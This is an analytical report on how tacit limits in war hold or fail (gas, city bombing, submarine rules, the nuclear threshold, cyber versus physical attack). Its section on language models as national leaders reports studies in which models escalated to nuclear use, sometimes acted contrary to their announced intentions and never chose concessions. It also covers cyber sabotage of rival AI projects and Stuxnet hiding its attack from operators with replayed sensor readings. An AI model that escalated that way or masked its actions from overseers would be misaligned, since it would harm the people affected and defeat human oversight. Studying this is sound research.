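| 11–12 May | British bombers attack Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident | Germany does not retaliate |
| 14–15 May | British bombers attack Aachen and Mönchengladbach | Germany does not retaliate |
| 15 May | Britain approves a strategic bombing offensive against Germany | German bombers keep to supporting the campaign in France, apart from four days of strategic raids there in June |
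| 24 August | Twelve German bombers miss factories and refineries some 20 miles east of London and bomb the city | Churchill calls for retaliation the next day |
| 25 August | Britain sends about 100 bombers to Berlin | Germany begins mass raids on London on 7 September |

Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, so the British raids of May crossed a German red line. Hitler did not retaliate. According to a general on his staff, he supposed that somebody had panicked under the strain of the Battle of France, or that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had acted on its own. He may have been partly right about the earliest raids. The British cabinet was still debating day by day whether to allow them, and one historian has suggested that Bomber Command went ahead without permission, though the evidence is inconclusive.

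Germany's conduct was already hard to judge when Britain approved its own bombing offensive on 15 May 1940. German aircraft had bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam the day before the British decision. Historians still disagree about whether these cities were defended, and so permissible targets, or whether the attacks were simply terror raids. A rule that protects only undefended cities makes such disputes likely.

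The August raid on London looked even more like a mistake than the British raids had. It involved twelve aircraft, did light damage and killed four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and when he learned of this one he was furious and sent the crews to the infantry. On 20 July, five weeks before the raid, Churchill had already asked about bombing Berlin in reply to attacks on London, and had named 1 September as a planning date. He might not have recognised the accident in the middle of a battle, but Legro thinks there is some evidence that he did and wanted an excuse. The claim that intercepted signals had told Churchill of Hitler's ban rests on one uncorroborated interview.

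Some historians think Churchill ordered the reprisal to provoke raids on London and draw the Luftwaffe, the German air force, away from the RAF's hard-pressed fighters. Direct evidence for this is thin, and the fighter force was in less trouble on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

Each leader interpreted the enemy's bombs in a way that suited what he hoped to do next. Hitler, who wanted peace with Britain so that he could turn east, saw the British bombs as a blunder. Churchill had written in July that he could see no way to victory except a devastating air attack on Germany, and he saw, or chose to see, the German bombs as a breach. In the calculation at the start of this report, the victim weighs the pattern of attacks before deciding how to respond, but in 1940 both leaders seem to have started with the response they preferred.

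### Submarines and armed merchant ships

The rule at sea was more exact than the one in the air. A submarine was not allowed to sink a merchant or passenger ship without making sure its crew and passengers were safe. This usually meant surfacing to stop and search the ship, which exposed the submarine to aircraft and other ships.

Hitler gave strict orders to follow the rule because unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War against Germany, and he did not want that to happen again. Nevertheless, on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain, Joseph Lemp, claimed that he had taken the ship for an auxiliary cruiser, a civilian vessel converted for war, because it was zigzagging without lights. In fact, the ship was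 not zigzagging and its lights were on. The evening was clear, and he had come within about 800 yards.

Britain announced that the sinking was deliberate. As defensive measures, it armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, in October, told them to ram submarines when they could. A gun on a freighter made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and search the ship as the rule required, and a freighter that radioed a submarine's position was acting as a scout for the navy. German submarine officers cited the British measures to argue for unrestricted attacks. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal declined to convict Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the submarines, for his campaign against armed British merchant ships.

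The British could complain about the sinking of the *Athenia*, and the Germans about the guns on British merchant ships. Both complaints had some merit, but they obscured how unequally the rule affected the two sides. Germany depended on submarines to attack British trade, while Britain's surface fleet had soon cleared much of Germany's trade from the sea. Ending the rule gave Germany many more ships to sink and exposed it to little retaliation in kind. Schelling argued that the side disadvantaged by an obvious limit will accept it because the alternative is no limit. But the German navy was better off with no limit, at least until the diplomatic consequences followed.

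One British captain kept to the rule when it made no military sense. On 12 December 1939, the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards, surfaced, and ordered it to stop. A German aircraft then drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops and was a legitimate target, so the captain could have torpedoed it without surfacing. In his patrol report, which Legro quotes, he wrote that he had no special instructions about the *Bremen* and considered himself bound by international law.

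### Rival explanations

Schelling's account fits the survival of the gas limit, but so do several others. It is easier to tell them apart by looking at predictions that the other accounts make and his does not.

His theory already includes fear of retaliation, since he thought that only the threat of a reply in kind enforced the understanding about gas. In his account, fear gives each side a reason to want a limit, and they choose "no gas" because it is simple. But if fear were the only restraint, we would expect a state to use gas whenever its victim could not reply in kind. Italy did use it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, and by 1942 reports reaching Britain left little doubt that Japan was using it in China.

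The United States, though, never used gas against Japan. Price and Tannenwald argue that it faced no threat of retaliation in kind, and that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of Pacific islands. The Allies burned such troops alive with flamethrowers instead. Price and Tannenwald probably understate the threat for the war as a whole, since the British army worried in 1942 that Japan might use gas in India. By 1944 that danger had passed, and British commanders still refused to accept evidence that the Japanese had used gas.

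Price and Tannenwald have a second objection, which I find harder to answer.

Fire raids on cities and attacks on civilian shipping were also horrible, so fear of retaliation should have restrained them too. It did have some effect. On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air, but the offensive began eight days later.

If military unreadiness kept gas out of the war, its use should have become more likely as stocks grew. Britain concluded from tests in December 1939 that it had a weapon of great potential value, and by 1943 the Allies were shipping gas bombs to Italy by the thousand. In the last months of the war, Germany gave its gas stocks and factories top priority for scarce transport, to avoid any incident that might give the Allies a pretext. Unreadiness may explain restraint in 1939 but is a poor explanation for restraint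 in 1944. Price and Tannenwald trace the unreadiness itself to legal and moral opposition, which they think had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. Price cites German evidence that the treaties were partly responsible for the low priority of gas there.

Richard Price attributes the restraint to the moral stigma of gas, which he thinks arose more from historical accidents than from the chemistry. One such accident was a publicity campaign after the First World War, in which the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare exaggerated the danger to win tariffs and funding, but frightened the public into demanding a ban. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* also reports his view that the taboo owes its strength more to history than to international law.

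The stigma theory predicts that states will hold back from using gas even when they have no retaliation to fear, as the United States did. It also predicts that they will not hold back against opponents they consider uncivilised. The 1899 declaration bound its signatories only in wars with one another, and Italy excused its use of gas by arguing that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Schelling's account does not explain the difference, because "no gas" is as simple a rule in Africa as in Europe.

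Stigma explains less well why the warring states held back gas but not submarine attacks or city bombing, because people had condemned all three. British commanders also often gave practical reasons for not using gas. In 1944 the chiefs of staff objected that it would take up bomber space that they wanted for explosives and incendiaries. Moral opposition to gas might have shaped that preference years earlier, but its influence would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary liking for familiar weapons.

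Legro focuses on the familiar weapons and argues that each armed service has a culture, a set of beliefs about the right way to fight. He says this culture affects both which accidents happen and how a government interprets them. The RAF had organised itself around strategic bombing. Hugh Trenchard, its chief for much of the 1920s, held that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the material damage by 20 to 1. German air doctrine put the destruction of enemy air power first, support for the army and navy second, and strategic bombing last. Dönitz trained his crews to attack merchant shipping, whereas British submariners prepared to fight warships, and the first ship they sank by mistake was another British submarine.

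Neither the British nor the German army much liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it and how it complicated the battlefield. German generals planned to win by rapid movement, and gas would have clogged their supply lines and slowed their advance.

Military culture predicts which side will break a limit and whether a stray bomb will end it, something the simplicity of a rule cannot predict. Legro tests this theory against seven outcomes from the three cases, and it predicts all seven correctly. The more usual theory, that armed forces always push for escalation, predicts three. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven outcomes come from two countries in one war and Legro judged both the cultures and the results. Culture also fails to explain why the Luftwaffe went on to bomb London for months. Its doctrine was the same in September 1940 as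 in May, but reprisal mattered more than doctrine once Britain had attacked Berlin on purpose.

The rival theories explain better than Schelling does why a government wanted to keep or break a limit, but they explain less about the form of the limit that survived. British planners thought that gas might help them break through if the advance in Italy or France stalled, which would have been a limited use against soldiers. No such exception took hold. That fits Schelling's view that neither side could count on the other to recognise a rule of "some gas", but a dislike of gas among the generals would have had the same result.

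### Why a line between targets is harder to keep

Any use of gas crossed the line, and victims could recognise it from the wounds it caused. Submarines and bombers were permitted weapons, and whether an attack with them crossed the line depended on the target, so the victim had to work out what the attacker had been aiming at.

At sea, the difficulty was distinguishing protected ships from legitimate targets, not aiming accurately. Lemp hit the ship he aimed at, but a liner might be carrying families, carrying troops or serving as a cruiser, and a freighter might have a gun. Each new British defence made the distinction harder to draw.

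The London raid of August 1940 shows the opposite fault. The targets were refineries and aircraft factories some 20 miles from the capital, easy to distinguish from it on a map, but the bombers could not reliably find them at night.

Most raids on industrial towns had both faults. In 1941 the Butt Report, an official British study of photographs taken by bombers, found that only one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. A circle of that radius covers about 78 square miles. If the bombs fell evenly across it, a factory site of a quarter of a square mile would receive about one in 300 of them, or closer to one in 900 counting the crews who never got that close.

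Nearly all the other bombs would land on whatever surrounded the factory. A force aiming at the houses would leave almost the same pattern of damage, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the victim would learn almost nothing about the attacker's intentions. The attacker also had little reason to preserve a distinction it could not make with its own weapons. In February 1942, Bomber Command received orders to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

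A ban on all bombing of the enemy's homeland would have been much easier to see, and the two sides came close to observing one for most of the first nine months. But it would have protected German industry while the German army overran France, and Britain abandoned it the week the invasion began. A class of targets makes a poor line when the targets are mixed in with others and the attacker can hit them only with inaccurate weapons, even if both sides can name the class.

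Governments later tried to make the distinction more precise in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The protocol also forbids attackers to treat several separate military objectives in a town as one large target, as the area raids of the Second World War did. Guided weapons can now hit one building and spare the next, but they do not help when soldiers and civilians use the same building, as they may in a data centre.

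## The line between nuclear and conventional weapons

Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, partly because the rule covered every use of it. The limit on nuclear weapons also covers every use, and it has lasted much longer. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, although nuclear-armed states have since fought in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine, and lost some of their wars.

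The line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not depend on the size of the explosion. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that the US Army fielded in the 1960s, had the force of 10 to 20 tons of TNT. The GBU-43, a conventional bomb that American forces dropped on Afghanistan in 2017, has a force of about 11 tons. The ammonium nitrate in the port of Beirut exploded in 2020 with many times the force of either. Yet firing a Davy Crockett in war would have been the first use of a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki, while the GBU-43 strike was in the news for about a week.

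A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris, so a victim can tell that the weapon was nuclear, much as doctors could identify mustard gas from the wounds. The debris shows that someone has crossed the line, but it doesn't explain why the line matters.

### Just another weapon

By the late 1950s, some American strategists were arguing that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was simply a form of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling accepted that the technical characteristics of such weapons no longer gave much reason to treat them as special. But he objected that the argument dealt only with what the weapons do, when the question was how enemies find limits and keep to them. Land a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border also differs little physically from land a hundred miles south of it, yet nobody doubted that the border could help to limit a war.

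People sometimes asked why nobody banned bows and arrows, which also kill and maim, if nuclear weapons were so terrible. Schelling replied that there is a tradition of using bows and arrows when they are useful, and a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. The limit consists of each side's expectation that the other will hold back, even though both declare that they are ready to fire and both might gain by it.

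Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write a rule for the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict size, targets, rate of fire or anything else, and they win a prize only if all the rules match. He predicted that people who wrote a simple, all-or-nothing rule would match others, and that the rest would match few or none. He gave no results to confirm this, but it is in line with his other matching problems.

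Smaller and more flexible weapons don't make a halfway limit easier to find. A ceiling of one kiloton is no more obvious than a ceiling of two, just as no version of a "some gas" rule stands out from the others.

Schelling concluded that the first use would do lasting damage, because enemies in the next war could no longer count on each other to abstain. If the United States used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, a small Nationalist-held island near the Chinese coast, he thought Washington should worry less about the island than about the precedent. The Chinese and Soviets, also concerned with precedent, might reply with nuclear weapons even if this did not help the invasion, because otherwise they would be accepting an inferior role in every later war. Schelling compared the situation to a schoolboy pulling a switchblade on his teacher, who then has to think about the knife, whatever they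 were arguing about before.

Schelling treated the antinuclear tradition as valuable, but also as something a government might still decide to break. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* that Gavin quotes, he considered coercive nuclear attacks on China and suggested that the stakes might equal or exceed "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions".

### Korea and the "tabu"

The tradition of not using nuclear weapons began in the Korean War. When the war started in June 1950, the United States had roughly 300 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union, which had tested its first the year before, had a handful, and China and North Korea had none. That November, as Chinese troops drove the American-led forces back, President Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in alarm. Truman later sent atomic bombs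 to the Pacific, but neither he nor his successor used one in three years of war that killed more than 30,000 Americans.

American leaders held back the bomb because they wanted to save the stockpile for a war in Europe, doubted it would do much against troops scattered through mountains, and feared losing their allies or bringing in the Soviet Union. Moscow and Beijing could not observe these motives, but they saw the United States come close to a rout without using its most powerful weapon. This was evidence that the United States was observing a limit, though it would have been stronger evidence if the bomb had obviously suited the terrain.

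The Eisenhower administration set out to abolish the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, according to the minutes, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. That October the administration adopted a policy paper, NSC 162/2, under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" if war came. In March 1955, during a crisis over Quemoy and other islands, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet.

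Eisenhower didn't act as though he believed it. When China shelled Quemoy again in 1958, some American commanders expected to use nuclear weapons early, but he insisted on starting with conventional ones. By 1964 official statements had come to match this practice, and President Johnson told a crowd in Detroit that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".

Schelling thought a government could deliberately weaken the line if it wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons. It could blast canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, or train friendly troops in poor countries by setting off real nuclear weapons near them. The United States ran a programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, Project Plowshare, but never dug a canal with them. A government that wanted to strengthen the line could negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and in Schelling's view even long discussion of a ban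 would help. The superpowers agreed to a partial test ban in 1963.

### Convention, taboo or advantage

Schelling explains the line as a convention, which each side keeps because it expects the other to and fears what would follow if neither did. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that it became a moral prohibition as well. In her account, American officials seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea, but by the time of Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991 many found it hard to see nuclear use as a real option. Her best evidence comes from wars against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it is not conclusive, because in Korea and Vietnam those enemies had allies who might have.

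A third view is that states have held back because they judged that using nuclear weapons would do them more harm than good. Costlow (2023), in *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, lists seven reasons why a nuclear-armed state might not use them against an enemy that has none. The attack might bring other states into the war, alienate allies, look like weakness, be out of proportion to what was at stake, encourage other countries to build their own bombs, or reduce the government's support at home. The seventh reason is morality, which Costlow doubts would matter much in Moscow or Beijing. If the enemy also has nuclear weapons, he adds other reasons, including the fear of uncontrolled escalation and the chance that air defences would stop the strike.

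There are so many possible reasons not to use nuclear weapons that almost any case of non-use will fit at least one. Several of these reasons also depend on the line already existing. Using a nuclear weapon would drive away a state's allies and look desperate, whereas using a slightly larger conventional bomb would not, because people regard nuclear weapons as different. A leader who weighs only the consequences is therefore partly weighing other people's belief in the convention or the taboo.

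A taboo should still hold people back when nuclear use would be useful, safe and no deadlier than the alternative, whereas calculation should not. No government has been in quite that position, but researchers have asked members of the public to imagine it.

### Asking the public

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, had a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, with the same expected number of civilian deaths. When both options had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about 51 per cent did. Most people therefore preferred not to use nuclear weapons when both options were equally likely to work,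 but many dropped that preference when the nuclear strike had the better chance.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, posed a much bloodier choice. In their scenario, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the invasion that followed has stalled. The United States can march on Tehran and lose an estimated 20,000 more soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad.

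| Proposed attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians expected to die | Preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the weapon, and that changed opinion by 11 percentage points. Multiplying the number of deaths by twenty changed it by 8 points. So the respondents did see the nuclear line, and gave it about as much weight as the lives of 1.9 million foreigners, which mainly indicates how little they weighed those lives.

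Later work has mostly confirmed that the aversion is conditional. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found nothing as firm as a taboo in any of them. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least. *Still Taboo?* (Koch and Wells, 2021) found that support fell when respondents received detailed, vivid information about what the weapons do. The short news stories in the earlier experiments may therefore have inflated approval.

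These surveys are evidence against a strong taboo among the public, although leaders might feel one that voters do not. They measured whether people wanted to cross the line, so they provide little evidence about Schelling's convention, which depends on whether each side expects the other to notice and respond. An American who would approve of a nuclear strike on Mashhad could still be certain that Iran, Russia and everyone else would regard it as a new kind of war.

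### Attacks that blur the line

The rule "no nuclear weapons" is clearest when the weapon explodes over a battlefield or a city. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. In a war, such an explosion might kill nobody directly. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing an orbital nuclear weapon that could disable large numbers of satellites, including Russia's own and those of neutral countries.

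A nuclear burst at high altitude can also produce an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, the Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, and the resulting pulse sends surges through power lines and electronics over a wide area. An attacker might hope the victim would respond in proportion, as it would to other damage to the grid. The victim might equally treat the blackout as a nuclear attack. If the limit on nuclear use is "none at all", as Schelling argued, both the explosion in space and the pulse break it. But no country has had to respond to either, so nobody knows whether governments would judge these attacks by the weapon used or by the number of people killed.

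A country whose nuclear forces come under conventional attack may fear losing them, even though no nuclear weapon has exploded. China's DF-26 missile can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an American strike on its launchers to protect aircraft carriers could look like the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, using drones hidden in lorries to hit strategic bombers at several air bases. Russia's published doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy strikes sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. It could conclude that the doctrine did not apply, because its land-based missiles and submarines were untouched. Ukraine also had an ordinary military reason for the raid, since the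 bombers had been launching conventional missiles at its cities. The episode suggests that a state can absorb some damage to its nuclear forces without treating the nuclear line as crossed, but it does not show how much.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also put AI language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the experiment reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

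Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed an updated version of Kahn's escalation ladder, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the actions described in words, without numbers ranking their severity.

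At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which targets the enemy's homeland. When one side used tactical weapons or went further, its opponent backed down only 18 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

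Payne reports that all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, but also that they discussed tactical nuclear use as an extension of conventional fighting. Both findings can be true if a model can recognise a threshold without giving it much weight. The models were far more reluctant to cross the higher line between tactical use and all-out nuclear war, but they did so in three games.

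That looks like evidence against Schelling's fear that no obvious limit would remain after the first nuclear shot. Heritage Foundation (2026) drew a similar conclusion from an exercise with human players and follow-up simulations by a language model, in which nuclear use in one region did not automatically become an all-out exchange. But the model had been trained on data from the exercise, so its similar results add little evidence. And Payne's players chose from a menu that listed limited nuclear use and strategic nuclear war separately, whereas real enemies would have to infer that division from the damage.

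Payne's own game shows how hard this could be. To imitate accidents, a rule occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew about the change. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The rule turned them into all-out nuclear war, and the opponent had no way to tell what GPT-5.2 had intended. Two of the three all-out wars happened this way, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count such accidents as the models' own behaviour. The objection is fair for all-out war, but it probably matters less for tactical nuclear use, which the models often argued for at length.

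Other researchers got a very different result by asking single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in which a real nuclear-armed state had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened nuclear force much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The answers were also unstable. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts.

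Some of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one use. Reaching 95 per cent would take a rate of about 9 per cent per decision. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows that a low rate per decision can still produce a much higher chance of nuclear use over many decisions.

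*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is the most direct test of a taboo. A model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game, where launching guarantees victory. Neither fear nor convention gives a reason to hold back, because the opponent cannot retaliate and there are no later rounds in which a precedent would matter. In one version, the country is about to win even without launching. When prompted in English in that version, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 of their runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

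With Japanese prompts, Sonnet's launch rate in that version fell from 40 per cent to zero, and Gemini Pro 3.1's fell from 53 per cent to 13. In English, Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words, and in 11 of the other 17. This roughly resembles a taboo, but it appeared in only some models and depended on the language. Touchent had also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly. The models that launched may therefore have been playing the game more than disregarding a taboo.

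GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, which allows a comparison:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Final move, no retaliation possible, English prompt | Every run |

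The percentages count different things, but the spread is too wide for that to explain all of it. The same model kept to the line or ignored it depending on the task. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, saw something similar with AI players in a border crisis. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's picked from a list, so they could not say which difference mattered.

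Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts instead. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve but has little on how to back down or accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use the weapons. They also warn that such games are evidence about language models, not human leaders. The warning applies to Schelling's theory too, because his books are among the texts they think the models learned from, so a model's statements about thresholds may only repeat what he wrote.

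## The line between cyber operations and physical attack

Using a nuclear weapon crosses a line however small the explosion, because people judge it by the kind of weapon it is. It is less clear how they judge cyber sabotage. If malware wrecks a machine that a bomb could have wrecked, the victim may judge the attack by its damage and treat it like a bombing, or judge it by its method and treat it as something milder. Most plans to sabotage a rival's AI project begin with cyber operations and keep physical strikes in reserve, so they rely on the victim treating the two differently.

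In Farrell and Glaser's (2018) account, American military doctrine looked mainly at effects, while its critics thought that saliencies mattered as well, and that bombing a country in reply to a cyberattack could be a dangerous escalation. International law leans towards effects. No treaty bans cyber weapons (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, *Too brutal for war*, 2026), and most lawyers hold that a cyber operation gives its victim a right of self-defence only if it does physical harm. That standard may be loosening, as the updated *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts apply international law to cyber operations, suggests that severe disruption of infrastructure could also count.

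In *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, Schneider (2019) argues that American strategy needs one threshold that keeps other states from answering US cyber operations with violence, and a higher one that deters them from crippling cyberattacks on the United States. She asks how the two can coexist. A rival that learns to tolerate American hacking may expect Washington to tolerate hacking in return.

### Surveys with matched effects

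Political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Sarah Kreps tested whether Americans judge an attack by its damage or its method, in an experiment they describe on the politics site Good Authority. Almost 1,100 US citizens, recruited through an online labour market, each read about a cyber, conventional air or nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with consequences ranging from mild to severe. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55 per cent to a conventional attack and 62 per cent to a nuclear one.

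Opinion on airstrikes shifted by 13 points between cyber and conventional attacks, but by only 7 between conventional and nuclear attacks. The larger shift doesn't show that the cyber line is stronger, since some people who read about a nuclear attack may have wanted a heavier response than airstrikes. Both figures are also rough, because the 1,100 respondents were spread across three kinds of attack and several levels of damage.

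Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the difference. Nobody had yet seen a cyberattack kill thousands, the deaths might come days later, the culprit is harder to identify, and cyberattacks may frighten people less. The last reason is doubtful. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on the same question, cites research that found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism, and concludes that the cause of the difference is still unclear.

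Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes a survey by Leal and Musgrave in which people chose harsher replies to a cyberattack as the harm grew, and treated billions of dollars in losses much like several deaths. This is compatible with people wanting a milder reply to a cyberattack than to a bombing with the same death toll.

The preference also holds when Americans are the attackers. Allison and colleagues showed 1,046 American adults hypothetical military strikes, randomly varying the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Expected deaths had the largest influence. When deaths and the chance of success were equal, respondents still preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, and finally chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

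### War games with officials

Officials, not members of the public, decide how to answer an attack. For *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Schneider therefore studied six war games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The players faced a crisis and could use any instrument of national power. The enemy launched large cyberattacks in all six games, and no American team retaliated for them. The organisers had told the players who was responsible, so uncertainty about the attacker cannot explain their restraint. One player said that cyber was "different psychologically".

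The same players were nervous about using cyber weapons themselves. In five of the six games they did so only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack. They feared that their own cyberattacks could lead to nuclear war, even though enemy cyberattacks did not provoke them. Attackers may therefore overestimate how strongly a victim will react, at least when the victim is the United States, which has plenty of other ways to respond.

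Players were much bolder in a later, better controlled game, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 people into 115 teams of four to six. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

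The teams were randomly divided into four groups. The first group received a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon to use against them. The third received the weapon and learned that the neighbour had one too, and the fourth was told of neither weapon.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used its cyber weapon in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
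|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and a weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is roughly three teams. It is clearer that teams wanted the cyber weapon. In the second scenario, about 30 per cent of the teams that had not received one included it in their plans anyway.

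Many players said they used cyber operations because they were a "less escalatory option", covert and perhaps deniable, but teams often combined them with physical attacks. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 20 planned to use only cyber operations, 19 combined them with other attacks, and 4 planned only other attacks. The victim of a combined attack would see its launch system fail as aircraft approached its missiles, and would have little reason to regard the cyber operation as a separate, milder act.

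Nobody played the neighbour, so the game shows how attackers expect a cyber operation to look, but not how a victim would see it. One team's plan hints at the victim's view. That team had both the cyber weapon and the weakness, and it authorised lower commanders to launch nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the team's command system. Other teams chose that same kind of attack as the cautious option.

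### Stuxnet and the plant at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges from the plant, more than a tenth of those installed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes Stuxnet as a reasonable explanation for the losses but not a proven one, since centrifuges of this type often broke anyway.

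An early version of Stuxnet trapped gas inside the centrifuges until the pressure strained their rotors. According to *To kill a centrifuge*, by Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, the code hid the attack from operators by recording 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replaying them in a loop to the control room. It also monitored the centrifuges and stopped before they failed all at once. If the attackers had let it continue, they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each controller they had infected. Langner thinks they held back because Iranian engineers would easily have traced a disaster on that scale to its cause.

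This was restraint in the ordinary sense, but Iran could learn nothing from it at the time, because a victim that does not know it is under attack cannot infer a limit from what the attacker spares. Even an Iranian engineer who later worked out the whole design would have learned little about the attackers' intentions, because a saboteur would have stopped short of catastrophe whether the aim was to stay hidden or to limit the conflict.

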